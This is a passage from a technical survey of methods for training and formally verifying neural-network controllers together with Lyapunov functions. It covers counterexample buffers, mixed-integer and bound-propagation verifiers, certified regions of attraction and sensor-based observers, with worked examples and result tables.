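The two rows with 211 and 64 binaries describe the same closed loop in different ways. The first uses a binary for each of the controller's 211 pieces, and the second derives the controller from the optimization problem that the controller solves. The version with 64 binaries was 12 times faster, although it needed more rounds. A classical method based on matrix inequalities solved this problem in only 39 seconds but failed on the four-state system.

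The verifier leaves out a small box around the equilibrium, as dReal's users did, but here a simple argument covers it. Inside the box, the closed loop is exactly linear, x_{t+1} = Ax_t, and for the first system in the table the eigenvalues of A have magnitude 0.54, so nearby states converge. With a quadratic V = xᵀPx, the change per step inside the box is xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x, which has the same sign all along a ray from the origin. The solver has checked that V falls on the surface of the box, so V also falls everywhere inside it except at the equilibrium.

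The theorem does not bound the number of rounds when no valid V exists, so the loop could run forever. It may still show that none exists, if the accumulated inequalities contradict each other. For the second two-state system, it ruled out every quadratic V in 4 rounds and every V of order 1 in 7. Like the 2017 bound, the theorem limits the number of solver calls but not the time each one takes.

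Gradient training of a network has no comparable guarantee, because V is not linear in the weights. A min-max step lowers the current worst violation but may create a bigger one elsewhere, and no quantity is guaranteed to shrink from one round to the next.

Some of the difficulty of finding a Lyapunov function remains even without a neural network. In *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022) study convex functions made of a fixed number of linear pieces. They prove that deciding whether such a Lyapunov function exists is NP-hard for systems that switch between linear modes. Their basic counterexample loop may not terminate, but a version with cutting planes does.

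### What the proof covers, and what it costs

The solver's proof applies to the piecewise-linear model, which is the system itself for Chen and colleagues' linear systems. Their model of a pendulum next to a wall is an approximation that replaces the sine of the angle with the angle, but the error is less than one percent at angles of at most 0.2 radians.

Dai and colleagues approximate every system with a network, so their proof doesn't guarantee anything about the original equations. The mean squared error was around 10⁻⁶ for the pendulum and the 2D quadrotor. For the 12-state 3D quadrotor it was around 10⁻⁴, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. Simulations of the original equations were encouraging but did not prove stability: the quadrotor always reached the target eventually, although V sometimes rose along the way.

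A bound on the model's error would extend the proof to the original system except near the equilibrium, as in Zhou and colleagues' method. If the predicted next state is off by at most e, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, V is certain to fall only where V > Le/ε₂. With L = 1, ε₂ = 0.1 and e = 0.01, the proof covers only states where V > 0.1. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a typical error of 0.01, but an average over samples doesn't limit the worst case. Later methods avoid the problem by enclosing the original equations between linear bounds.

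The other drawback is solving time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. That number is proportional to the number of neurons whose sign the bounds leave undecided. The 116 hidden neurons for the 3D quadrotor allow up to 8 × 10³⁴ on-off patterns. Branch and bound skips almost all of them, but training still took about three days. Tighter bounds leave fewer neurons undecided but take longer to compute.

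Schwan and colleagues avoid both the training loop and the search for V when a trusted but slow controller already exists. They use a MIP to find the largest difference between that controller's output and the output of the network meant to replace it. If the controller is designed to tolerate disturbances of at least that size, the closed loop with the network is also stable.

When V and the controller are both unknown, calling the solver at every training step remains the main bottleneck. In *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic*, Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues reduce the number of calls by first training both networks on simulated trajectories without the solver, then running the min-max method. On two systems with only two states each, this cut the average total time from 34 minutes to under 2 for a pendulum, and from 4 minutes to 15 seconds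 for a vehicle following a circular path.

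## Buffers that reuse counterexamples, from 2023

In the methods of 2019 to 2021, training had to wait for a solver to find counterexamples. Wu and colleagues found most of theirs with fast projected gradient descent (PGD) searches and stored them to reuse in later updates. Their algorithm, DITL, still calls a mixed-integer solver, but only after each round of training. DITL learns V and a controller, both ReLU networks, for discrete-time systems.

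### What goes into each batch

A round consists of N gradient updates followed by one call to the verifier. For every update, DITL assembles a new batch from three sources:

- a random draw of fixed size from a buffer B, which starts as a random sample of the region and then receives every counterexample that PGD finds;
- the counterexamples that PGD finds for the current networks, starting from fresh random states;
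- a set W of all the counterexamples that the verifier has returned since training began.

PGD searches both for states where V is low and for states where V rises the most. At each step it moves every coordinate by the same amount, in whichever direction makes the violation worse. Many searches end at states that violate no condition. A filter discards these states, although it can keep near misses, where V falls by less than a small threshold.

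Training draws a fixed number of states from B because a batch that contained every past counterexample would keep growing and slow down each update. B includes random states because training on counterexamples alone can distort V and the controller in parts of the region without counterexamples. Wu and colleagues keep old counterexamples because these are often the hardest states to learn.

Every batch includes all of W, so the computation W requires is not fixed and grows with its size. The verifier checks the region in separate cells and can return a state from each. The region for a pole balanced on a cart has about 400 cells, so one failed check of the region could add hundreds of states to W.

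A state in W also has much more influence than one in B. If B holds 10,000 states and each update draws 100 of them, a particular state in B appears in about 5 of 500 updates, while a state in W appears in all 500.

For the decrease condition, the loss at a state x is

max(0, V(f(x)) − V(x) + η),

where f is the closed loop and η is a margin. Once V falls by more than η at a stored state, that state adds nothing to the gradient. An outdated counterexample therefore wastes some computation but does not pull the weights in a wrong direction.

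Wu and colleagues handle positivity in one of two ways. The first removes the bias terms from V, which makes V(0) = 0 automatically but leaves the network less flexible, and penalizes a guaranteed lower bound on V over the whole region whenever that bound is negative. The second keeps the biases, subtracts V(0) from the output, and penalizes states where V doesn't exceed V(0) by a margin that grows with distance from the origin.

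Both the controller and V are pretrained before joint training begins. The controller either learns to imitate LQR or comes from reinforcement learning. It is then held fixed while V is trained using only PGD.

### Two rounds with a single weight

A system with two states and one trainable weight shows how the three sources interact. Let

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.6y_t, y_{t+1} = 0.3x_t + 0.5y_t,

on the box where x and y lie between −1 and 1, and let V = |x| + c|y|. At (1, 0), V goes from 1 to 0.5 + 0.3c, so it falls only if c is below 1.67. At (0, 1), V goes from c to 0.6 + 0.5c, so it falls only if c is above 1.2. By the triangle inequality, these two conditions also guarantee that V falls at every other state except the equilibrium.

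The margin is zero and the learning rate is 2, so a violation at (1, 0) lowers c by 0.6 and one at (0, 1) raises it by 1. Each round has two updates. Each update draws two states from B and runs one PGD search with six steps of length 0.1. The middle columns of the table list the violations in each batch.

| Update | c before | From B | From PGD | From W | c after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
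| Round 1, first | 1.7 | none | (1, 0), V rises by 0.01 | none | 1.1 |
| Round 1, second | 1.1 | none | none | none | 1.1 |
| Round 2, first | 1.1 | none | none | (0, 1), V rises by 0.05 | 2.1 |
| Round 2, second | 2.1 | (1, 0), V rises by 0.13 | none | none | 1.5 |

The first search starts at (0.4, 0.6) and reaches (1, 0), which goes into B. The update lowers c too far. The second search starts at (0.9, 0.2) and reaches its step limit at (0.3, 0.8), where V still falls, so the filter discards that point and c doesn't change. The verifier then returns (0, 1), which goes into W.

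In round 2, the state in W pushes c up to 2.1, which is too high. The last draw from B happens to include (1, 0), and this old counterexample brings c back to 1.5. The verifier accepts the result.

This draw happened to include (1, 0). If B started with 20 random states, a draw of two includes it only about one time in ten. If this draw had missed (1, 0), the verifier would have rejected V again and training would have needed a third round.

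### Bounding the real equations

Dai and colleagues replaced each system with a ReLU network so that a mixed-integer program could describe it. Wu and colleagues use the original equations, converted to time steps of 0.05 seconds. They divide the box into cells and, on each cell, find two linear functions that bound the next state from below and above. The program allows any next state between these bounds. If V decreases for every allowed next state, it also decreases for the real one. The program still encodes the two networks exactly.

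For any Lipschitz function, a simple pair of bounds starts from its value at one corner of the cell and widens at the fastest rate the function can change. Where the function is convex or concave, much tighter bounds are possible. For example, sin θ is concave for θ between 0.5 and 1, so it lies above the straight line between its endpoints and below its tangent at the midpoint. These lines are at most 0.023 apart, whereas the simple bounds are 1.0 apart at the far end of the cell. Halving the cell reduces the gap between the tighter bounds to about a quarter, but only halves the gap between the simple ones.

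For the pendulum in these experiments, a gap of 0.023 in sin θ becomes an uncertainty of about the same size in the next angular velocity. The check can succeed only if V falls by enough to offset the effect of this uncertainty. This is harder near the equilibrium, where V falls only slightly at each step, and for the cart the cells there are half as wide as elsewhere.

The bounds can lead to a false counterexample, in which the solver picks a next state that the real system would not reach. The verifier checks for this by computing the real next state and evaluating V there. If V falls, the counterexample is false, so the verifier splits the cell and computes tighter bounds on the pieces. It can therefore start with fairly few cells and add more only where the bounds are too loose.

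If the cells have to be checked one after another, Wu and colleagues save time by rechecking only those that failed. They check the whole region again once none of those cells fails, because an update that fixes one cell may make another fail.

### Finding the level in a shell outside the box

A discrete step can jump over the surface of the box, so Wu and colleagues minimize V over a shell that extends from that surface to a bound on how far one step can carry the state. They set the level ρ just below this minimum.

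A state in the box with V ≤ ρ cannot leave the box in one step. If it did, its next state would lie in the shell, where V is greater than ρ, but V falls at every step that starts in the checked region. The check leaves out states very close to the equilibrium, so the box has to be large enough that one step from those states cannot leave it.

The shell can be wide. The pendulum's box extends to 12 in each direction, and according to the bound Wu and colleagues use, the motor, gravity and friction together could change the angular velocity by up to 10.6 in one step at the box's edge. The shell therefore extends to about 22.6, and V has to stay large throughout it, although V's training states come from inside the box. For a vehicle following a path, the shell extends only from 3 to 3.1.

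The cart's shell extends from 1 to about 3, but the surface of the box alone would have given the right level. The cart's V is a ReLU network without bias terms, so doubling its input doubles its output. V therefore grows steadily along every ray from the equilibrium, and its minimum over the shell is on the surface of the box.

### What the theorem proves near the equilibrium

Like earlier methods, DITL leaves out a small neighborhood of the equilibrium, in this case a box of half-width ε = 0.1. Wu and colleagues define a property called ε-stability, which requires that

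- V(0) = 0;
- outside the excluded box, V is positive;
- outside the excluded box, V falls by more than some fixed amount ζ > 0 at every step.

From this they prove three results about trajectories that start in the certified set.

Every such trajectory starting at x₀ reaches the excluded box within about V(x₀)/ζ steps, because otherwise V would become negative outside the box. For example, if V(x₀) = 1 and ζ = 0.001, this takes at most 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds.

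If the state leaves the excluded box again, one step can carry it only a limited distance, so V is at most c₂ε afterwards, where

c₂ = max(L_V, 1) · L_f · max(1, L_π + c₁).

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the controller, and c₁ε bounds the error in the controller's output at the equilibrium. From then on, the state stays in the set where V ≤ c₂ε and returns to the excluded box infinitely often. This requires that c₂ε be less than ρ and that the box of half-width c₂ε fit inside the checked region.

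The bound can be quite loose. For the pendulum with the LQR controller that training starts from, L_f is about 3.2 and L_π is about 3.0. With these values, the formula allows a single step from the excluded box to take the state as far as 0.94, measured by its largest coordinate, but the actual limit is about 0.21. Wu and colleagues don't report values of c₂ for their trained networks.

The third result is that a small enough ε makes the final distance from the equilibrium as small as desired. The proof keeps V and the controller fixed while ε shrinks, so both must also pass the check at the smaller ε. The experiments tested only ε = 0.1, so they prove practical stability but not convergence to the equilibrium.

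### Results on three systems

The table gives averages over ten random seeds, with failed runs counted as zero area. The last column is the certified area or volume as a share of the checked box. In the rows marked "solver only", counterexamples during training come from the mixed-integer solver instead of PGD.

| System | Half-width of box | Time | Certified ROA | Successes | Share of box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
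| Pendulum | 12 | 8 seconds | 61 | 100% | 11% |
| Pendulum, solver only | 12 | over 300 seconds | 42 | 80% | 7% |
| Path tracking, starting from LQR | 3 | 10 seconds | 8 | 100% | 22% |
| Path tracking, starting from reinforcement learning | 3 | 14 seconds | 9 | 100% | 25% |
| Path tracking, solver only | 3 | over 550 seconds | 1.1 | 10% | 3% |
| Pole on a cart | 1 | 0.9 hours | 0.021 | 100% | 0.1% |

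The 14 seconds do not include the roughly 155 seconds of reinforcement learning beforehand. On the pendulum, the average certified area was more than four times that of the next-best method, LQR. On path tracking, it was about five times that of the next-best method, sum-of-squares programming. Both of these classical methods took less than a second.

However, the pendulum is a fairly easy test. Yang and colleagues point out that the motor can apply about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts. The methods also checked different regions, and a larger region allows a larger certified set.

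A later result suggests that much of the gain did not depend on V being a neural network. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) used the same two systems, boxes and input limits, and included a quadratic V for comparison. They trained a neural controller to fit this V and extended Wu and colleagues' verifier to handle the quadratic terms. The certified area was 60 on the pendulum, about the same as DITL's average, and 12 on path tracking, which was larger than DITL's average. So some of DITL's advantage over LQR probably came from the trained controller and from being able to check a larger box.

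The cart result is more relevant to scaling, because the other methods had all failed on this system. Yang and colleagues later certified a cart model trained with DITL using a different verifier, and the check took about two minutes. But the certified set is tiny, with the same volume as a four-dimensional cube that extends 0.19 from the equilibrium in each direction. The check also excludes everything within 0.1 of the equilibrium.

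### What the solver-only test leaves open

Replacing PGD with the solver made training much slower and less reliable, so finding counterexamples quickly clearly helped. The test is weak evidence about the buffer, though, because it changes several things at once. The solver takes far longer to find each counterexample, so fewer updates fit into the time limit (600 seconds for the pendulum). Fewer counterexamples also reach the buffer, and they come from a different kind of search.

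The version that Wu and colleagues verified with dReal also used PGD. It solved the pendulum but not the cart, and on path tracking it succeeded in 60 percent of the runs that started from LQR and none of those that started from reinforcement learning. A fast search during training was therefore not enough without a verifier that could complete the verification.

Wu and colleagues did not test the effect of reusing counterexamples on its own. Such a test would keep PGD, the verifier and the number of updates the same, and change only whether old counterexamples appear in the batch.

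### The planar drone that was only partly checked

Wu and colleagues also reported that all runs succeeded on the planar drone with six state variables, which they call PVTOL. The runs took 13 hours on average, and the certified volume was 0.011.

The coding error that Yang and colleagues found made the solver skip states it should have checked. The check was supposed to cover every state in the box except those close to the equilibrium, meaning every state whose largest coordinate in absolute value is between 0.1 and 1. The code instead applied the 0.1 minimum to the smallest coordinate in absolute value, so the solver skipped every state with even one coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value.

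In six dimensions, if every coordinate must be between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value, the check covers only 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, of the box. It misses, for example, an aircraft that is in the right place and not moving but is tilted by 0.5 radians. It also misses states that most converging trajectories must pass through. All six coordinates must fall below 0.1 before the state reaches the excluded box, and the state enters the region the solver never checked as soon as the first one does.

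Yang and colleagues could reproduce the published result with the code that Wu and colleagues had released by December 10, 2023. A version from December 29 corrected the error but could not finish training on this system. The largest system that DITL verified was therefore the cart, which has four state variables.

The mistake was in a constraint that defined where to search, not in the theorem or the algorithm. A solver proves only the formula it receives, so an error in the formula can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Checking the finished networks with separately written code can catch such errors, and Yang and colleagues found this one while comparing their own verifier with DITL's.

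### What later methods keep

Later researchers still combined search that takes little compute with sound verification, but stored the counterexamples differently. In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) learn V for existing controllers that steer the position and orientation of rigid bodies. They have no formal verifier for most of their systems and rely on a more thorough search at the end.

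| Method | Counterexamples from the search | Counterexamples from the final check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | keep all, draw a fixed number | keep all, use all in every batch |
| Yang and colleagues | keep all, train on all | none, because verification follows training |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | keep until the round ends, then start a new buffer | keep all, use all in every batch |
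| Tariq and colleagues | keep the newest 16,384 of each type, draw 1,024 | keep tens of thousands in a separate set, which supplies half of each draw |

Yang and colleagues train on every counterexample found so far, so the computation per pass grows with each iteration, which Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid. If each iteration adds 1,000 states and makes one pass over the data, the hundredth pass covers 100,000 states, and all the passes together cover about 5 million. With small networks on a graphics processor, this may still take little time compared with repeated calls to a solver.

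Ledesma Martin and Pauli follow DITL closely but refill the buffer with new random states at the start of every round, which discards the counterexamples PGD found against earlier versions of the networks. Counterexamples from the verifier, which take more compute to find, stay in a permanent set, as in DITL. This set matters only if the first verification fails. Training with a generic network for V averaged 5.4 rounds on each of the two systems. When V was a network whose output is positive by construction and grows at a controlled rate, all five pendulum runs passed in the first round and never used the permanent set.

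Tariq and colleagues limit both stores. After training, they search the estimated region for remaining failures and "pin" up to 4,000 states of each type. They add eight slightly shifted copies of each pinned state where V fails to decrease, much as Abate and colleagues surrounded each counterexample with random points. They then continue training for up to six rounds, drawing half of every counterexample batch from the pinned states. The ordinary buffers start each round empty, so only the pinned states carry over.

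None of these four papers isolates the effect of reuse. A stored state can help only if a later update breaks a condition that an earlier update had repaired, as happened at (1, 0) in the example above. The papers don't report how often this happens.

The closest evidence comes from a test in which Tariq and colleagues left out the rounds with pinned states. This made no difference on two of five systems. On the other three, the share of randomly drawn starting states inside the estimated region fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. But leaving out these rounds removes the extra training as well as the pinned states, so the drop could come from either. The extra rounds often brought no improvement. In 44 of 65 cases where they trained V from scratch, Tariq and colleagues kept the version from before the first such round.

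Dai and colleagues' earlier comparison even suggests the opposite, since min-max training, which stores nothing, was more reliable on their two larger systems than accumulating counterexamples. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storage either, because the two methods also computed their gradients differently. DITL's buffer also contains random states, which address the overfitting that Dai and colleagues suspected, so they may matter as much as the old counterexamples.

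## Checking only inside the level set, and verifying once after training, 2024

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers who used solvers trained V to decrease at every state in a box and proved that it did, but their guarantee covered only the largest sublevel set that fit inside the box. The states outside that set, often most of the box, took up training and solver time without adding to the guarantee.

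Yang and colleagues require V to decrease only inside the sublevel set. They also train without a verifier, using only projected gradient descent (PGD) to find counterexamples, and then check the finished networks with a neural network verifier called α,β-CROWN. With these changes, they certified controllers that receive sensor readings instead of the full state.

Earlier methods had also restricted the check to a sublevel set. Sum-of-squares programs do it with a multiplier, and Richards and colleagues did it by checking grid points in order of increasing V. But α,β-CROWN and mixed-integer solvers need an explicit region such as a box, whereas a sublevel set depends on V and changes shape during training.

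### One condition with two ways to pass

Let B be the box, f the closed loop, and S the set of states in B where V(x) < ρ. Every state x in B must satisfy at least one of these conditions:

- V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and f(x) is in B;
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

If every state satisfies at least one of the two conditions, S is a certified region of attraction (ROA). To prove this, take any state x in S. It fails the second condition, so it must satisfy the first. The next state is therefore in B, and its V value is at most (1 − κ)V(x), which is less than ρ. So the next state is also in S, and the same argument applies to it. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t V(x), which tends to zero as t grows.

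The state then converges to the equilibrium x*, because V can be small only near x*. Yang and colleagues define V as

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + |(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)|₁,

where φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix and ε is a small positive constant. The first term is never negative, and the second is at least ε times the distance to x*. Dai and colleagues had used a similar formula without the absolute value around the network term, so they needed a solver to check that V was positive. Yang and colleagues also use a quadratic alternative, V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*).

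With time steps of 0.1, the scalar system from the first section becomes x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 0.1x_t³. No V can meet the old condition on the box [−1.1, 1.1], but V = x² meets the new one with κ = 0.01 and any level up to 0.95. The highest level certifies every |x| < 0.97. With κ = 0.1, the highest level is only 0.49, which certifies |x| < 0.70, because near ±1 the state moves inward too slowly to meet the faster rate.

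### A disc becomes a square

Yang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a two-dimensional system, x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1u_t, and the controller u = −x. The closed loop multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step. Let B be the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, V = |x|² (the squared distance from the origin), and κ = 0.1. V falls by 19 percent at each step, so it meets the required rate everywhere.

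On the boundary of the square, V is smallest at the middle of each side, where it equals 1. The earlier methods would therefore certify the disc |x|² < 1, which has area π. Under the new condition, ρ can exceed 2, the value of V at the corners. S is then the whole square, with area 4, because every next state is also in the square.

The certified region is only 27 percent larger here, but in six dimensions, certifying a whole cube instead of the largest ball inside it would make the region about twelve times larger.

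The example is favorable because every trajectory moves straight toward the origin. Suppose the closed loop also rotated the state by 45 degrees at each step. The corner (1, 1) would then move to a point on one axis, 1.27 from the origin and outside the square. The highest valid level would be 1/0.81, or about 1.23, and S would be the part of a disc of radius 1.11 that lies inside the square. Its area would be 3.59, still larger than that of the original disc.

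### Were the earlier sets invariant?

Yang and colleagues also argue that the sets from earlier methods may not be invariant, meaning that a trajectory could leave them. They make this criticism of three groups, but it applies to only one, and only in part.

Chang and colleagues worked in continuous time, where a trajectory can't jump over the boundary, so their sublevel sets are invariant, apart from the effects of the small ball they left unchecked. Wu and colleagues worked in discrete time, but their search of the shell outside the box already rules out such jumps.

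Dai and colleagues minimized V only over the boundary of the box, so a discrete step could in principle jump over it. But their closed loop is continuous, because it consists of ReLU networks and clipping, and this rules out most such jumps. In particular, the connected piece of the sublevel set that contains the equilibrium is invariant. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so the next states from this piece form a connected set that includes the equilibrium. If some of them were outside the box, others would have to lie on its boundary, where V is at least ρ. But V decreases at every step, so it is below ρ at all the next states, and they stay in the box and in the same piece.

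A state could leave the box only from a separate piece of the sublevel set elsewhere in the box. The new condition also covers this case because it tests the next state directly.

The other criticism, that the earlier sets were smaller than necessary, holds for all three groups.

### Training with gradient search alone

The training algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Sample states on the boundary of the box and use PGD to move them along it towards lower V. Set ρ to γ times the lowest value found, where γ is a constant greater than 1.
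2. Sample states inside the box and use PGD to move them towards larger violations.
3. Add the resulting states to the training set, which keeps all earlier ones.
4. Train the networks on the whole set for several passes.

Training starts with a small box and gradually enlarges it. Because γ is greater than 1, the sublevel set can extend past the boundary. In the square example, the lowest boundary value is 1, so γ has to exceed 2 before S includes the corners.

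PGD may miss the lowest value of V on the boundary, which makes ρ higher than intended. This can't make the final proof wrong, because the verifier later checks that no state in S leaves the box. The proofs in the earlier methods depended on a guaranteed minimum.

Let F(x) = V(f(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x), which is positive where V falls too slowly. Let H(x) be the distance by which the next state lies outside the box, added up over all coordinates. The violation at x is

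max(0, min(max(0, F(x)) + c₀H(x), ρ − V(x))),

where c₀ is a positive weight. It is zero exactly when x satisfies the new condition.

Because of the minimum, training can repair a violation in two ways. Suppose ρ = 1, and at some state V = 0.9, F = 0.03 and H = 0. The two terms are 0.03 and 0.1, so the gradient comes from the first, and training makes V fall faster. If V is 0.99 instead, the second term is 0.01, so training raises V until the state is outside S.

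The second kind of repair shrinks S. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, point out, training could satisfy the condition trivially by making S negligibly small. Yang and colleagues counteract this with a set of candidate states that S should contain. They add the penalty

c₁ · Σ max(0, V(x_i)/ρ − 1),

which lowers V, relative to ρ, at each candidate x_i that is still outside.

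Irregularly scattered candidates can pull the set in conflicting directions and make the decrease condition harder to satisfy. Yang and colleagues first take candidates from a single level set of the quadratic V from LQR. Once S reaches a reasonable size, they can choose new ones just outside it. Shi and colleagues regard the reliance on LQR as a burden for users.

A further penalty on the absolute values of the weights keeps the networks from changing too sharply, which makes verification easier.

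The printed violation formula is zero and flat around almost every state that passes, so PGD has no gradient to follow unless its random starting point already fails. Wu and colleagues' search follows the change in V itself, so it can also move from a passing state towards a failing one. The released code may handle this differently.

### How bound propagation proves the condition

α,β-CROWN computes guaranteed bounds on a function over a whole box. One neuron is enough to show how. The system from the section on mixed-integer programs, without its controller, was

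x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + ReLU(x_t − 1), with V = |x|,

on the box from −3 to 3. V rises at x = 3, so the old condition fails. Let κ = 0.1 and try to prove the new condition for ρ = 1.5. For x ≥ 0, the decrease condition requires

D(x) = 0.9V(x) − V(f(x)) = 0.4x − ReLU(x − 1) ≥ 0.

The simplest method bounds each term separately. Between 0 and 3, 0.4x is at least 0 and ReLU(x − 1) is at most 2, so D is at least −2. This combines the smallest value of the first term, at x = 0, with the largest value of the second, at x = 3, even though both terms depend on the same x.

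Linear bound propagation keeps this connection. ReLU(x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 3, and between these points it stays on or below the line (2/3)x. So D is at least 0.4x − 0.667x = −0.267x, which is never below −0.8. This bound is better but still negative, and V − ρ can be as low as −1.5, so the verifier has not yet proved either part of the condition. It splits the interval in half and computes new lines on each half.

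| Values of x | Lower bound on D, terms bounded separately | Lower bound on D, straight lines | Lower bound on V − ρ | Result with straight lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | −2 | −0.8 | −1.5 | split |
| 0 to 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | proved: V decreases fast enough |
| 1.5 to 3 | −1.4 | −0.8 | 0 | proved: outside S |

On the first half, the new line is x/3, so D is at least 0.067x, which is never negative. The next state is at most 1.25 there, so it stays in the box. One split is enough, but the verifier would have to cut the range from 0 to 1.5 into four pieces if it bounded the terms separately.

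This splitting is branch and bound. The verifier has to prove only one of the two alternatives on each piece, and which one it proves can differ between pieces. This lets a verifier that accepts only boxes check a condition on a curved sublevel set.

For a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backward. At each neuron whose input can change sign, it replaces the ReLU with a line above or below it, depending on whether the neuron raises or lowers the output. It ends with a linear function of the state, whose minimum over a box is easy to calculate. Li and colleagues explain that one such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

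The line above a ReLU is fixed by its endpoints, but the line below it can have any slope between 0 and 1. The α in the verifier's name refers to choosing these slopes to tighten the bound. The verifier can also bound sines and products with lines, so it works with the system's actual equations, whereas Dai and colleagues had to replace them with a network.

With several state variables, the verifier also has to choose which one to split. One common rule is to multiply the slope of the linear bound in each direction by the width of the piece in that direction, then split the variable with the largest product. If the slopes are 0.1 and 2 and the widths are 3 and 0.5, the products are 0.3 and 1, so the verifier splits the second variable even though the piece is narrower in that direction.

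Suppose a piece extends from −a to a around the equilibrium at zero, with a below 1. V and V(f(x)) both have a kink at zero, and the lowest straight line above 0.5|x| on this piece is the constant 0.5a, so the bound on D is negative at x = 0 however small the piece is. Cutting exactly at zero solves this, because both functions are straight on each side. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favor such cuts.

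Software may also allow a small tolerance. Li and colleagues' example code requires V(f(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) to be less than 10⁻⁶ rather than at most zero. Like Dai and colleagues' tolerance, this leaves a small neighborhood unproved. If κ = 0.1, that neighborhood is the set of states where V is below 10⁻⁵.

### The largest level that passes

If the condition holds for one level, it also holds for every lower level, because S shrinks as the level falls. Yang and colleagues can therefore find the largest provable ρ by bisection. They start with the estimate from training. If it passes, they multiply it by a fixed factor until verification fails, and if it fails, they divide until verification succeeds. They then repeatedly test the midpoint between the highest level that passed and the lowest that failed.

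In the one-neuron example, the true limit is 5/3, or about 1.667. Starting from 1.5 with a factor of 1.2, the verifier accepts 1.5 and rejects 1.8. It then accepts 1.65 and rejects 1.725, 1.6875 and 1.66875. With a tolerance of 0.02, the search stops here because the gap between 1.65 and 1.66875 is smaller than that, and the certified level is 1.65.

The printed algorithm stores each midpoint as its result before testing it, so as written it would return 1.66875 here, a level that failed. A correct implementation has to return the highest level that passed.

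Levels near the limit also take more work to verify. In the example, the verifier needs two pieces between 0 and 3 for ρ = 1.5 but seven for ρ = 1.6, because it has to separate states where V still decreases fast enough from nearby states where it doesn't. Every level in the bisection needs its own verification run. *Two‑Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes a verification scheme that avoids this bisection.

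### Verification times

Yang and colleagues first ran their verifier on networks that Wu and colleagues' method, DITL, had trained.

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | DITL's mixed-integer verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| Path tracking | 2 | 11.7 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 129 seconds | 448 seconds |
| Planar drone (PVTOL), part of the box only | 6 | 217 seconds | 1,935 seconds |

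On the pendulum, starting the program took most of the 11.3 seconds. The advantage grew with the size of the system, to a factor of 3.5 on the cart and 9 on the drone, where both verifiers used the incomplete region from DITL's faulty code. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs and Wu and colleagues ran their solver on CPUs.

Yang and colleagues also plotted the certified sets for the pendulum and path tracking. With the same networks, the new condition gave a larger set than DITL's own check, so the difference comes from the condition.

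They then trained their own networks. In the last two rows of the next table, the controller receives only sensor readings, and the number of variables includes the errors in its estimate of the state.

| System | Variables checked | V | Verification time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | neural | 33 seconds |
| Path tracking | 2 | neural | 39 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | quadratic | 1.1 hours |
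| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | quadratic | 94 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor with lidar | 8 | quadratic | 8.9 hours |

All the controllers are neural networks, but V is a network only for the two smallest systems. For the two quadrotors, the largest systems, V is quadratic, so the certified set is an ellipsoid, possibly cut off by the box. The matrix that defines the ellipsoid has 21 independent entries for the six-dimensional quadrotor and 36 for the eight-dimensional one. The quadrotor results show that the method can verify a neural controller together with a trained quadratic V, but they provide little evidence about neural Lyapunov functions.

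Yang and colleagues let the user choose between a quadratic and a neural Lyapunov function V, since quadratic functions are often easier to train and interpret, while networks can represent more shapes. They also trained a neural V for the pendulum with an angle sensor, but with a torque limit about four times as high.

Shi and colleagues later measured the areas of the certified sets. For the pendulum, the area is 239, about 41 percent of the box. Wu and colleagues' own runs on the same box produced areas averaging 61, with a maximum of 123. For path tracking, the area is 18.3, about half of the box, compared with a maximum of 16 for DITL.

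For the quadrotor with full state information, the volume is 3.29, or 0.12 percent of the box. Because the state space has six dimensions, a box one third as wide as this one in every direction would have about the same volume.

### Controllers that see only sensor readings

Most robots can't measure their whole state. A controller may receive only an output y = h(x), such as the angle of a pendulum but not its velocity. It then needs an observer, which keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state and corrects it with each new reading. Yang and colleagues train a network φ_obs to do this:

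x̂_{t+1} = f(x̂_t, u_t) + φ_obs(x̂_t, y_t − h(x̂_t)) − φ_obs(x̂_t, 0).

Here f(x, u) is the system before the controller is substituted in. The first term predicts the next state from the current estimate. The other two terms correct the prediction using the difference between the actual and expected readings. If the readings agree, the correction is exactly zero, so an estimate that matches the true state will still match it at the next step.

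The closed loop now depends on both the true state x and the estimation error e = x̂ − x. Yang and colleagues treat the pair (x, e) as one state and apply the same theorem to it, so V must decrease as x and e change together. If the check succeeds, both x and e converge from every pair in S. The drawback is that this state has twice as many dimensions as x.

For linear systems, the best controller needs only the estimate x̂. Yang and colleagues also pass the raw reading y to their controller, so it can respond differently to two true states with the same estimate. During training they penalize the observer's error in predicting the next state, because without this penalty the observer can easily become unstable.

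For the pendulum, they limited the torque to one third of the largest torque that gravity exerts, which makes the control problem much harder than in the earlier neural work.

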